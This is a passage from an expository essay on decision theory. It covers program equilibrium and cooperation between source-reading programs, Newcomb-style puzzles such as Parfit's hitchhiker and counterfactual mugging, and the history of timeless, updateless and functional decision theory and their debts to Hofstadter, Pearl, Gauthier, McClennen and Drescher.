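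Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet (2010) showed how players can do this without a shared coin. Each player chooses a commitment device that responds to the other player's device. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) uses a similar technique with programs. In a simple version, Ann and Ben each pick 0 or 1 at random and write it into their program. If the numbers match, Ann's program defects and Ben's cooperates. If they differ, the roles are reversed. Neither player can bias the result, because the other's number is as likely to match theirs as to differ. The programs also compare the rest of their texts and defect if they find any other difference.

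Fortnow also dropped Tennenholtz's ban on loops. In his model, players can submit any program, but a player's payoff shrinks slightly with every step her program takes, and she gets nothing if it never halts. A program can therefore simulate an opponent that has departed from the agreement, with only a small loss of payoff, and then play the reply that hurts the opponent most. The opponent can't prevent this by stalling, because it would lose its whole payoff.

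Fortnow applied this to a game in which two players each name an integer. The larger integer wins $100, and a tie splits the money. The game has no Nash equilibrium, since a player can always do better by naming a large enough number. But suppose both players submit a program that names 1 if the other program matches it, and otherwise simulates the other program and names a number one higher than its output. Each player then gets slightly less than $50, and a player who switches to a different program gets nothing.

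### Cooperation by proof and by simulation

Comparing texts is fragile, because two otherwise identical programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment. In 2014, LaVictoire and colleagues studied programs that look for proofs instead. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if their texts differ, rather than each waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Let the statement be that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Both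 FairBots therefore find the proof and cooperate.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that proof may be impractical when the opponent is hard to interpret, as a large neural network is. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld had proposed a program that only needs to run its opponent. With a small probability *ε* it cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates at once. Every program above it in the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If *ε* is 5%, each choice takes 20 runs on average, counting the original program. An opponent that always defects gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is well below the 3 each player gets when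 both cooperate.

With three players, the simulations may never end. Each program has to simulate two others, so each run starts 2 − 2*ε* new ones on average, which is more than one if *ε* is below one half. A program could instead simulate one opponent picked at random, but then it might punish the wrong player. If Ben defects in that simulation, the result doesn't show whether he is cheating or punishing Carla because she cheated in his own simulation.

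Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many rounds of simulation to run, and each program passes a shortened version to the programs it simulates, so the process must stop. The programs can then look back over several simulated rounds, as players do in a repeated game, and check who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation with this shared randomness can sustain any feasible payoffs strictly above the threat points. They also prove that simulation without it can't sustain all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, although programs that recognize behaviour are still sturdier than programs that recognize text.

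### Exact reading and partial detection

Gauthier's translucent people detect one another's dispositions imperfectly, so his argument works only if there are enough cooperators and they recognize one another often enough. A program that compares another program's text with its own never mistakes a defector for a copy of itself, so even a single pair of such programs in a population of defectors does better than the defectors.

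Capraro and Halpern's translucent players come between the two. If one player decides to defect, the other detects it with probability *α*, so defecting has an expected payoff of 5 − 4*α*, as shown earlier. Submitting an always-defecting program against a self-recognizing one is equivalent to defecting when *α* is 1, so the payoff is 1.

The equilibrium can hold even if programs sometimes misread each other. Suppose a self-recognizing program mistakes a defector for a copy 10% of the time. *α* is then 0.9, and the defector gets 1.4 on average. If two copies also fail to recognize each other 10% of the time, independently, they average 2.89 each, about twice what the defector gets. But a defecting program that passed for a copy 60% of the time would average 3.4, more than the copies get. Partial detection supports cooperation only while cooperators are hard to imitate, which is why Frank's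 theory depends on emotions that people can't easily fake.

Comparing exact text is also a narrower test than Gauthier had in mind. His constrained maximizers can recognize each other however they acquired their disposition, whereas Tennenholtz's program defects against a program with the same disposition if its text is laid out differently. Danielson's programs and FairBot are closer to Gauthier's idea because they respond to what the other player would do.

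The accounts also differ on when the other player can react. Capraro and Halpern's player has to notice the decision to defect while she can still change her own move. A program's reaction is already written in its text. If the players move in turn, a program written to return cooperation will do so even after the first player has committed himself. This would stop Hobbes's Foole from defecting, provided that he can't rewrite his program once the other player has moved.

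### Whether submitting a program is a commitment

The strongest objection to treating program equilibrium as a solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma rests on that proviso. A player who submits a program gives up the freedom to choose her move later, and shows the other player that she has done so. Schelling's bargainers did the same with contracts and bets. On this view, Tennenholtz has described a different game, in which submitting the self-recognizing program is already rational under orthodox theory if the other player submits it too.

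The objection is correct about what the theorems prove. Tennenholtz defines program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, and Kalai and his co-authors called an early version of their paper *A commitment folk theorem*. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer could determine the moves without having the authority to carry them out, but the equilibrium requires its output to be binding. If Ann can read the output "cooperate" and then choose for herself, the dominance argument applies to her again. She gets 5 by defecting against Ben's cooperation, and Ben can foresee this.

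The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for transparent people. A player who can see that you intend to cooperate may still have no reason to expect you to do so when you would gain by defecting. The article finds conditional strategies more convincing as designs for agents than as moves that people make, and Danielson used them as designs. A designer wants to know which program will do well against many opponents. She can choose one that passes up a gain during play, without having to show that doing so is rational at that moment.

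This gives Danielson a good answer about design but a weaker answer to Gauthier's original question. According to Danielson's encyclopedia article, he expected ethics to solve the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in his 1992 book, which is impossible according to game theory, while Binmore and the philosopher Brian Skyrms expected less in later work. If Danielson's programs succeed because they can't reconsider, they show the value of being unable to reconsider, but not that a person who can reconsider should still cooperate.

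Program equilibrium applies directly where players actually submit programs. Cooper and colleagues suggest smart contracts (agreements that a computer carries out automatically), transparent institutions, and AI systems whose source code others can read. The orthodox account is less useful to an agent that discovers its opponent already has its source code. If the agent can still change its mind without changing the opponent's copy, it should defect according to causal decision theory. An opponent that has read the code may have predicted this, which would leave the agent in much the same position as someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the predictor has filled the boxes.

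## What each theory recommends in the same cases

Nearly all the theories described so far favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They disagree more often about whether an agent should pay after learning something that seems to make paying pointless. Two cases of this kind have become standard tests.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging

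In **Parfit's hitchhiker**, you are dying in the desert when a driver offers you a lift to the city for $1,000, which you would have to withdraw there. She can't make you pay, but she can detect a lie with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares value your life at $1,000,000. If the driver is equally good at recognizing honest promises, someone who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone who wouldn't pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

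Once you reach the city, you are in the position of Hobbes's Foole after the other party has kept its side of the agreement. A causal decision theorist keeps the $1,000 because paying would gain her nothing, and an evidential decision theorist keeps it because she already knows she is safe. If they can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave them both in the desert.

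Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Parfit's hitchhiker is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in another form. The driver rescues you only if she predicts that you will give up $1,000 once you are safe, and the predictor fills the box only if she predicts that you will give up $1,000 after seeing the million. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that this is because the threat of death is more vivid, or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral.

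In **counterfactual mugging**, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay on tails. The coin has landed tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 if the predictor is perfect, and it remains the better policy as long as he is right more than 50.5% of the time. After tails, paying only costs you $100. The hitchhiker who pays has already had her life saved, but someone who pays after tails has received nothing and never will.

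### The verdicts compared

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the theory's principles, and a dash means that the theory gives no verdict. The verdicts for constrained maximization also draw on Gauthier's wider principles about dispositions and commitments, because most of these cases involve no bargain. The verdicts for resolute choice are for an agent who made her plan before the prediction or the coin toss. The "recognized cooperator" is someone who you can tell is likely to cooperate but who doesn't reason as you do.

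| | Super-rationality | Constrained maximization | Resolute choice | Drescher | Timeless | Updateless | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | One box* | One box* | One box* | One box | One box | One box | One box |
| **Transparent boxes, million in view** | — | One box* | One box* | One box | Unclear | One box | One box |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy** | Cooperate | Cooperate* | Cooperate* | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
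| **Prisoner's Dilemma with a recognized cooperator** | Defect* | Cooperate | Depends* | Depends* | Depends* | Depends* | Depends* |
| **Toxin puzzle** | — | Drink | Drink* | Drink* | Unclear | Drink* | Drink* |
| **Parfit's hitchhiker** | — | Pay* | Pay* | Pay* | Unclear | Pay* | Pay |
| **Counterfactual mugging** | — | Pay (1986)*, refuse (1994)* | Pay* | Unclear | Refuse* | Pay | Pay* |

### The link to the other player

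For most of these theories, whether to cooperate with the recognized cooperator depends on how he decides. Suppose he models your reasoning, and cooperates 90% of the time if you would cooperate and 20% of the time if you would defect. With the usual payoffs, a functional agent expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so it cooperates. Now suppose he goes only by your reputation, and is 90% likely to cooperate whatever you decide today. The functional agent then expects 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, so it defects. A resolute chooser would also plan to defect, because in this case her plan doesn't affect what he does.

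Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates in both versions. She compares the 2.7 she expects from cooperating with the 1 she would get if nobody cooperated, and ignores what she could gain by cheating. Danielson objected to this feature when he argued for exploiting unconditional cooperators. Hofstadter's argument doesn't apply to either version, because it requires the players to reason alike.

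A functional agent also disregards some correlations that an evidential agent acts on. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case they call "XOR blackmail". You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether it is true, and sends you a letter if exactly one of two things is the case:

- you have no termites and will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter, or
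- you have termites and won't pay.

An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, since paying would be proof that the house is sound. But a disposition to pay affects only the circumstances in which the letter comes, not whether there are termites, so both causal and functional agents refuse. The paper considers this a better test than the smoking lesion, which it calls "badly confused" because it requires agents to be unsure of their own desires.

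### Before and after the observation

Causal and evidential agents who see a million in a transparent box treat it as given. A functional agent uses what it sees only to identify the output it is choosing, which is its response to a full box. It then considers what would probably follow from each response, including that the box might have been empty.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent would take both boxes if it saw that the large one was empty.

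- If its response to a full box is to take one, it expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- If its response is to take both, it expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

It therefore leaves the thousand even with the million in view.

What timeless decision theory recommends about the boxes and the driver depends on whether the agent holds fixed everything it has seen. If it does, it takes both boxes and refuses to pay. If it allows that a different output would have led it to see something else, it takes one box and pays. Counterfactual mugging avoids this ambiguity, because the coin would have landed tails whatever the agent's output was. An agent that takes tails as given refuses to pay. Drescher's principle seems to imply the same, since you would still have lost the toss if you paid. But he also compared general rules for treating others, and comparing rules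 before the toss would favour paying.

Gauthier's two principles also disagree here. In 1986 he held that it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. The disposition to pay is worth $4,950 in advance, so paying is rational. His 1994 test compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. On tails, you would be $100 better off without the commitment, so you should refuse. Under both principles, the hitchhiker should pay, because losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert.

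Judging dispositions instead of acts is not enough to justify paying the mugger. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* makes this point with a deterministic coin, which could never have landed heads. An agent who evaluates her dispositions *after* learning that the coin landed tails gives no weight to heads, so she counts a disposition to pay only as a loss of $100.

The same post adapts a case by the philosopher William MacAskill to show the harm that ignoring an observation can do. You must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box covers your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, and taking that box will burn you to death. A predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there only because he predicted that you would take the right-hand box on seeing it. A functional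 agent compares a near certainty of cleaning with a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death, and takes the left-hand box. The post reports that Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, called this kind of recommendation "insane".

The reasoning is the same as with the transparent boxes, so anyone who wants to pay the driver but avoid the bomb needs a principle that separates the two cases. Gauthier's 1994 test separates them by whether the person who follows through is still better off than if they had never been committed to doing so. The hitchhiker who pays is better off, but the person who takes the left box with the bomb is much worse off. The test also rules out paying the mugger, however, and to adopt it, Gauthier had to stop endorsing most threats.

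Yudkowsky and Soares accept a less gruesome result of the same kind. A blackmailer writes a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. A functional agent refuses even after the blackmail arrives, because an agent that refuses will rarely receive any. If the chance that she wrongly predicts payment is *e*, refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000. The agent should therefore refuse if *e* is below 0.1% and pay if it is higher.

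### When the reward is for an intention

The toxin puzzle differs slightly from the hitchhiker because Kavka's billionaire pays for an intention. If his device in effect predicts whether you will drink, a functional agent drinks for the same reason that it pays the driver. But if he would also pay for an intention that you later drop, the best policy is to form the intention and then pour the toxin away, which Kavka thought nobody could knowingly do. Whether a theory recommends drinking therefore depends partly on what agents can intend.

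A resolute chooser drinks because she made a plan, whereas an updateless or functional agent doesn't need to have made one.

### The nearest academic theories

Gauthier discussed Newcomb's predictor in his 1989 paper "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor", one of several from which he developed his 1994 argument. His general view was that a way of deliberating is rational if using it has the best effects. This favours taking one box, because agents whose deliberation leads them to one-box get the million.

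Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that it would be strange if the correct theory were one you would want to hide from a beloved daughter, in case she adopted it and did worse. Their argument faces the same objections as Gauthier's view, that a useful theory may be false and that a demon might reward people for believing a false one. They can answer the second objection by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in that problem and not on how it reasons.

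Other philosophers asked whether rational agents need to be able to bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) studied puzzles with infinitely many choices in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (published in *Mind* in 2004). In one, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on without end. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she will lose 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any single piece can't change whether she accepts infinitely many, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost 1. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that Eve isn't irrational, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

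Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replied that Eve would face a different problem if she could bind herself, so her success there doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster here. He described a "cohesive" decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. She looks for the complete strategy *S* with the highest value of

CoEU(*S*) = Σ ic(*w* : *S*) × iu(*w*),

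where ic(*w* : *S*) is the probability that her *initial* beliefs give to the possible world *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*, and iu(*w*) is how much she initially values that world. She then performs the act that *S* prescribes. She needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment to do this.

This is very close to updateless choice, but Meacham left open how to interpret "on the supposition that she follows *S*". On a causal reading, the agent should take both boxes if the prediction was made before she was born, because no strategy of hers could have influenced it. On an evidential reading, she should take one. Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, regardless of when the prediction was made, but on the grounds that the predictor's model computes the same function as the agent.

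Schwarz discusses two more theories of this family in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. Wolfgang Spohn argued in a 2012 paper that causal decision theorists should take one box. According to Schwarz, Spohn endorses binding oneself to one-boxing in advance, even without knowing that one will ever face the problem. In Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", an agent chooses acts by asking whether agents who do well are disposed to perform them.

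Schwarz accepts that an ideally rational agent might bind herself in this way, but he denies that she would then *decide* to take one box. She would just carry out her earlier decision, like an automaton. He also doubts that it is wise to bind oneself without knowing what lies ahead. In a case he calls "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this new problem, but those who would take one box in the original get $1,000, while those who would take both get $1,001,000. If you will face one of the two problems and don't know which, a disposition to one-box in the original gives you higher expected winnings only if the original is at least slightly more likely.

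By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, Newcomb's Revenge is unfair because the payoff depends on what you would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the two problems, since both demons reward a disposition. They do differ in one way, because in the original problem the rewarded disposition is to perform the act you are now considering. This may justify treating the two cases separately when comparing theories, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose a disposition without knowing which demon she will meet. An updateless agent that thought the second demon more likely would have reason to take both boxes in the original problem. The verdicts in the table are for an agent that doesn't think this.

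### Choosing the output of a computation

The later theories added an explanation of why a choice and a prediction go together. Both can be outputs of the same computation, run in several places. An agent following functional decision theory therefore imagines that output changing simultaneously in its own head, in a twin's and in a predictor's model. When it sees a full box, it can allow that its reasoning might be happening only inside the predictor's model.

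Hofstadter's schoolchildren also get the same answer because they do the same sum, but he didn't turn the comparison into a rule for dealing with predictors. Drescher connected the two problems but had no test for which links count. The shared computation provides that test, because a predictor's model depends on the computation and a lesion or a termite infestation does not. The agents also don't have to show each other their dispositions or plans, as Gauthier's and McClennen's agents do. Twins who have never met can cooperate if each knows that the other runs the same computation.

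The 2017 paper evaluates one output at a time, though it favors a version that compares whole policies. According to the paper, the choice of version matters in certain problems with several agents, but in none of the problems it discusses.

The paper doesn't explain how to find out what depends on a computation. If a function returns "cooperate", it does so by logical necessity, and supposing that it returned "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. The paper assumes that the agent already has a diagram of what would change under such a supposition, and describes how to construct one as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The diagram is easy to draw for an exact copy, but nobody has shown how to tell whether two people who reason in roughly similar ways are computing the same function, so the theory does not yet settle whether they should cooperate.

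## The debts acknowledged from the start

The first publications on timeless and updateless decision theory acknowledge some of their predecessors. Such an acknowledgement can mean that an author took an idea from someone, reached it independently and then found someone who agreed, or cited someone in order to disagree.

Publication dates do little to show whether a book from 2006 gave Yudkowsky an idea or merely confirmed one he already had. He posted a sketch of his timeless decision theory on 19 August 2009 and finished the long paper in 2010, but he had evidently worked out some of the theory earlier. People on LessWrong were already discussing it that August, before he had published it, and one reader of *Towards a New Decision Theory* complained that they mentioned it "as though it refers to something real".

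### Dai and the forum

Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009 because he saw "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish soon. He described it as a synthesis of "ideas discussed in this forum, along with a few of my own". He named Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark, but not Hofstadter, Drescher, Gauthier, McClennen, Schelling or Pearl.

One of Dai's examples was counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on 19 March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki. Dai wrote the problem as a short program. If the coin lands so that the agent has to pay, the program runs the agent's decision procedure, and if it lands the other way, the predictor examines the same procedure.

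Another example came from a post by Yudkowsky. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the ball will be red. Dai's agent looks for the rule that would score best on average over all the orders in which the balls could come out, without ever revising its beliefs. If the first ball is red, the best rule gives 4/9 for the next, since the second ball is also red in 4/9 of the orders that begin with red. An ordinary Bayesian would reach the same answer by updating.

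Dai took from Tegmark the hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. He suggested that a general decision theory should allow for this by default. The theory could then treat an agent's choice as affecting every structure that depends logically on the agent's decision procedure.

Dai credited the forum with the ideas he had not thought of himself, but its members may have got them from reading Hofstadter or Drescher.

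Dai also resisted Hofstadter's conclusion about people. In the comments, he imagined two programmers who each design an AI, knowing that the AIs will play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. He didn't think it irrational for people to defect in such a game, so he expected both programmers to make their AIs defect. One commenter asked how he could apply the same reasoning to every player and still call their decisions "logically independent". Hofstadter had asked his friends much the same question. Dai answered by imagining a player with a brain lesion that makes him defect but doesn't affect his programming skill. If everyone else cooperated, that player would take "everyone else's lunch money". Binmore's objection to the argument from symmetry relies on a similar case, in which one player departs from the shared reasoning by mistake.

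### Hofstadter

Yudkowsky acknowledged Hofstadter in the long abstract of his 2010 paper, writing that timeless decision theory "formalizes Hofstadter's 'superrationality'" and can, under certain circumstances, allow both players to cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He thus credited Hofstadter with having the idea first and claimed the mathematics for himself. He didn't say there whether he had learned the idea from Hofstadter or recognized his own view in Hofstadter's work.

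LessWrong's later entry on superrationality says that Yudkowsky "shared the same core intuition", which also fits either history. It adds that Hofstadter coined a new word because economists had already settled on a meaning for "rational", while Yudkowsky tried to reclaim the old word. This may explain why LessWrong's writers use "superrational" only occasionally, even when discussing Hofstadter's problem.

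Hofstadter appears in the paper's reference list only as co-editor of *The Mind's I*, an anthology containing a story Yudkowsky cites. The list includes neither his columns nor *Metamagical Themas*. Superrationality was known in these circles, though, since futurists had argued about it on the Extropians list in 2006.

Hofstadter's players cooperate because they are certain to choose alike. Part of formalizing the idea was generalizing this condition. In a reply to Dai's post, the timeless agent cooperates only if choosing to do so makes the other player's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs.

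With the usual payoffs, let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and *b* the probability that he cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*a* and defecting has one of 1 + 4*b*, so the agent should cooperate if *a* is greater than (1 + 4*b*)/3. If *b* is 0.2, *a* must be above 0.6. If *b* is at least 0.5, no link between the players is strong enough to justify cooperating. Superrationality is the case where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.

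### Pearl's causal graphs

Yudkowsky's clearest methodological debt is to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose arguments in *Causality* (2000) he called "extremely compelling". Pearl represents causal relationships as arrows between variables. In his example, the season affects rainfall and whether a sprinkler is on, both of these affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

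A wet pavement is evidence of rain, unless you wet it yourself. Pearl represents your intervention in a causal graph by deleting the arrows into "wet" and fixing its value. The arrow from "wet" to "slippery" remains, so you still expect the pavement to be slippery.

Yudkowsky used this distinction to state the two older decision theories. With *u*(*x*) for the value of an outcome *x*, they assign an act *a* the following values:

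- evidential: Σ *u*(*x*) *p*(*x* | *a*)
- causal: Σ *u*(*x*) *p*(*x* | do *a*)

The evidential theorist treats her act as something she has observed, while the causal theorist treats it as an intervention.

Pearl's graphs also require the unexplained influences on different variables to be independent. Yudkowsky showed what goes wrong otherwise with a die whose result is sealed in two envelopes, one sent to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. In each place, a confederate rolls another die and adds its number to the one in the envelope. A graph with no connection between the two places makes the sums independent. But if the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelope is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune can't be 4. The graph needs a variable for the shared number, with an arrow to each sum.

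Timeless decision theory treats a shared computation like the number in the envelopes. Two copies of an agent may know everything about each other's circuits and still not know what their common program will output. Yudkowsky added a variable for that output, with arrows to both copies' choices. The agent then chooses as though it were setting this variable. Pearl's experimenter sets physical variables, such as whether the pavement is wet, and Yudkowsky himself extended this to the output of a computation.

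Yudkowsky also departed from Pearl in wanting a theory in which the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Pearl's experimenter intervenes from outside the causal graph, which is impossible if the graph covers the entire universe.

### The decision theorists in the 2010 paper

Yudkowsky wrote the paper for students and professionals in decision theory, and cited many academics in the field in order to argue with them. He treated Nozick more as a source. Nozick had challenged one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases where an act is only a symptom of something bad. Yudkowsky called this challenge "a very insightful agenda" that later writers had often overlooked.

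He answered it with a case he called Newcomb's Soda. You drink one of two sodas at random, without knowing which. The first gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the second for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda gets $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. In the past, 90% of people who chose each flavour had drunk the soda that produces a desire for it.

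An evidential theorist choosing after the soda values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. If she could commit before drinking, her choice would not be evidence about the soda. Vanilla would then be worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so she would commit to vanilla. But in Newcomb's problem, everyone would commit in advance to taking one box. Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla. He admitted that the sample was small, but it included people who one-box without following evidential theory.

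Yudkowsky cited Gibbard and Harper's claim that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the symptom cases, and disagreed with it. Gibbard and Harper also thought it absurd for someone who can already see the million to leave the thousand. Yudkowsky replied that people could never change theories if they rejected every new one that recommended something absurd by the old one's standards.

Yudkowsky made similar use of the philosopher James Joyce's defence of causal decision theory. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she wishes she were the type who leaves the money, but says she only envies another person's options. Yudkowsky took her wish as evidence against the theory. Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who will take one box, so Rachel is wishing for a different way of deciding. He called a theory **reflectively inconsistent** if an agent who follows it would wish to follow another.

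Martin Gardner tried to make two-boxing look inescapable by putting a large number in the second box. You receive the million if the number is prime, and the predictor chose a prime only if he expected you to take that box alone. Gardner pointed out that no act of will can make a number prime. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that nothing we do can change our own decisions either, although our decisions still determine outcomes. The example nonetheless suited Yudkowsky's theory, which is about the outputs of computations, because it involves a fixed mathematical fact that depends on a prediction of your choice.

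Yudkowsky knew he was not the first to defend one-boxing. He cited Marion Ledwig's 2000 complaint that people kept arguing for it without a formal theory of rational choice, and he meant his paper to supply one.

Yudkowsky could not trace one of his debts, to a paper on how dynamic inconsistency can make information harmful. Its title gave him an idea for a new version of Newcomb's problem before he had even read the abstract. In 10% of cases the predictor fills the box after you choose, and otherwise he fills it beforehand. A causal theorist who doesn't know which case she is in takes one box, because a 10% chance of causing the million to be there is worth far more than $1,000. If, before the predictor has done anything, a friend offers to tell her which case it will be, she should refuse to listen. She would probably learn that the predictor was going to move first, and would then take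 both boxes and get only $1,000.

### McClennen, Parfit and the missing names

Yudkowsky discussed McClennen's 1985 paper at some length and used one of its games. In that game, Row moves before Column, and Row's payoff comes first in the table.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by defecting whatever Row does. Row foresees this and defects, so each gets 2, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Row would cooperate if he could count on Column to do the same, which is why McClennen blamed the result on Column's own disposition to maximize. Column might pay for a device that binds her to cooperate, but she would save that expense if she could simply resolve to cooperate.

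Yudkowsky accepted this advantage of resolve but argued that it is "better still to have no need of resoluteness". He imagined a resolute causal agent who expects to face predictors but doesn't know what problems they will set. Her best resolution is to act like an ideal agent who always makes the choice she would have wanted to commit to. Once she resolves to do this, she behaves exactly like the ideal agent. Yudkowsky seems to have drawn on McClennen for the problem and part of the argument, while rejecting resolve as the final answer.

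Yudkowsky took the hitchhiker from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and called it the best intuitive case he had heard for considering how one's dispositions affect others. It suited him because the driver wants only to be paid, not to reward irrationality. Parfit was an opponent, though, because he had denied that acting on a useful disposition is always rational.

Yudkowsky answered the objection that real people are not transparent by saying that they are "not perfectly opaque, either", and referred readers to the psychologist Paul Ekman's work on facial expressions. Gauthier had made the same point with his translucent agents, but he thought people had to recognize one another often enough for constraint to benefit them. Yudkowsky set no such minimum. He argued that even if a driver's judgment depended only very slightly on a causal theorist's disposition, the theorist would miscalculate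 the value of her options. He conceded that a link this weak might leave the best choice unchanged.

The reference list omits Gauthier, Schelling and Lewis. Gauthier's omission is more noticeable because Yudkowsky cites a paper by McClennen from the same 1985 collection that published Gauthier's early account of constrained maximization. Yudkowsky also remarks in a footnote that Column would be wiser to resolve to cooperate *if Row does*, which is the promise Schelling recommended to a second mover.

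Yudkowsky did not cite these sources, but he may still have read some of them. The previous August he had talked about throwing out the steering wheel in the game of Chicken, so he had already learned some bargaining theory, directly or indirectly.

### Drescher

Yudkowsky cited Drescher's *Good and Real* in a footnote listing "other decision theories introduced in the literature", along with a paper by Arntzenius and one by Robert Aumann and two colleagues. He didn't say there how Drescher's theory compares with his own, or whether he owed anything to it.

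People on LessWrong liked Drescher's book much more. Yudkowsky called it "still *the* reductionist book for now", meaning the best defence of the view that everything, including minds and choices, is made of simpler physical parts. One reader wondered whether Drescher should sue the whole forum for plagiarism "or the other way around", and another thought the book was practically LessWrong in print.

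When Dai worried that academic decision theorists had not responded to Drescher, Yudkowsky replied that this didn't concern him in the least. He promised to write someday about the virtue of *zs'hanh*, an invented word for contemptuous indifference to what others are doing. Dai pointed out that they were discussing what Drescher was doing, and Yudkowsky answered, "Not those others." His view of an idea evidently depended little on whether academics had taken it up, although his 2010 paper was an attempt to persuade them.

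By 2009 LessWrong was also influencing Drescher. Less than two days after Yudkowsky posted his sketch, people were commenting on a LessWrong post about timeless decision theory and Drescher's "meta-circular" approach. At that year's Singularity Summit, Drescher ended his talk by comparing his account with Yudkowsky's theory. He later preferred updateless decision theory to his own attempts, which also suggests LessWrong's influence.

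It is less clear what Yudkowsky took from Drescher. Drescher's book came out three years before Yudkowsky's sketch, and the two men had talked at length. But when Yudkowsky criticizes Drescher's subjunctive relation and his claims about morality, he sounds more like someone assessing an ally than acknowledging a source. He could still have learned from the book and found it incomplete.

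## The debts recognized late

LessWrong's writers acknowledged Hofstadter and Pearl from the start, but they didn't know that game theorists had already studied programs that read each other. Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote on the forum as cousin_it, worked out such a program independently in 2009 and learned of the earlier ones in 2012.

### Slepnev's prefix program

Slepnev imagined a tournament of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas between programs that receive each other's source code. His entry began with a fixed block of code he called PREFIX, which used quining to refer to its own text. His program cooperated if the opponent's program began with the same block, and otherwise ran a subroutine called "anythingElse", which each author could write as they liked.

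Two programs that share the prefix therefore cooperate, no matter how much the rest of their code differs. J. V. Howard had proposed much the same thing in 1988, with programs comparing only a shared subroutine.

Slepnev first claimed that adding the prefix could never hurt a program, so a single entry like his would start a chain reaction until everyone cooperated. A reader called Warrigal pointed out that it could hurt, because a program with the prefix can no longer defect against others that have it, and Slepnev corrected the post. Suppose a share *k* of the prefix programs you meet would cooperate with programs that lack the prefix, while the rest would defect against them. With the usual payoffs, defecting without the prefix gets you 5*k* + (1 − *k*) = 1 + 4*k* on average, and adding the prefix gets you 3. Adding it is better only if *k* is below one half.

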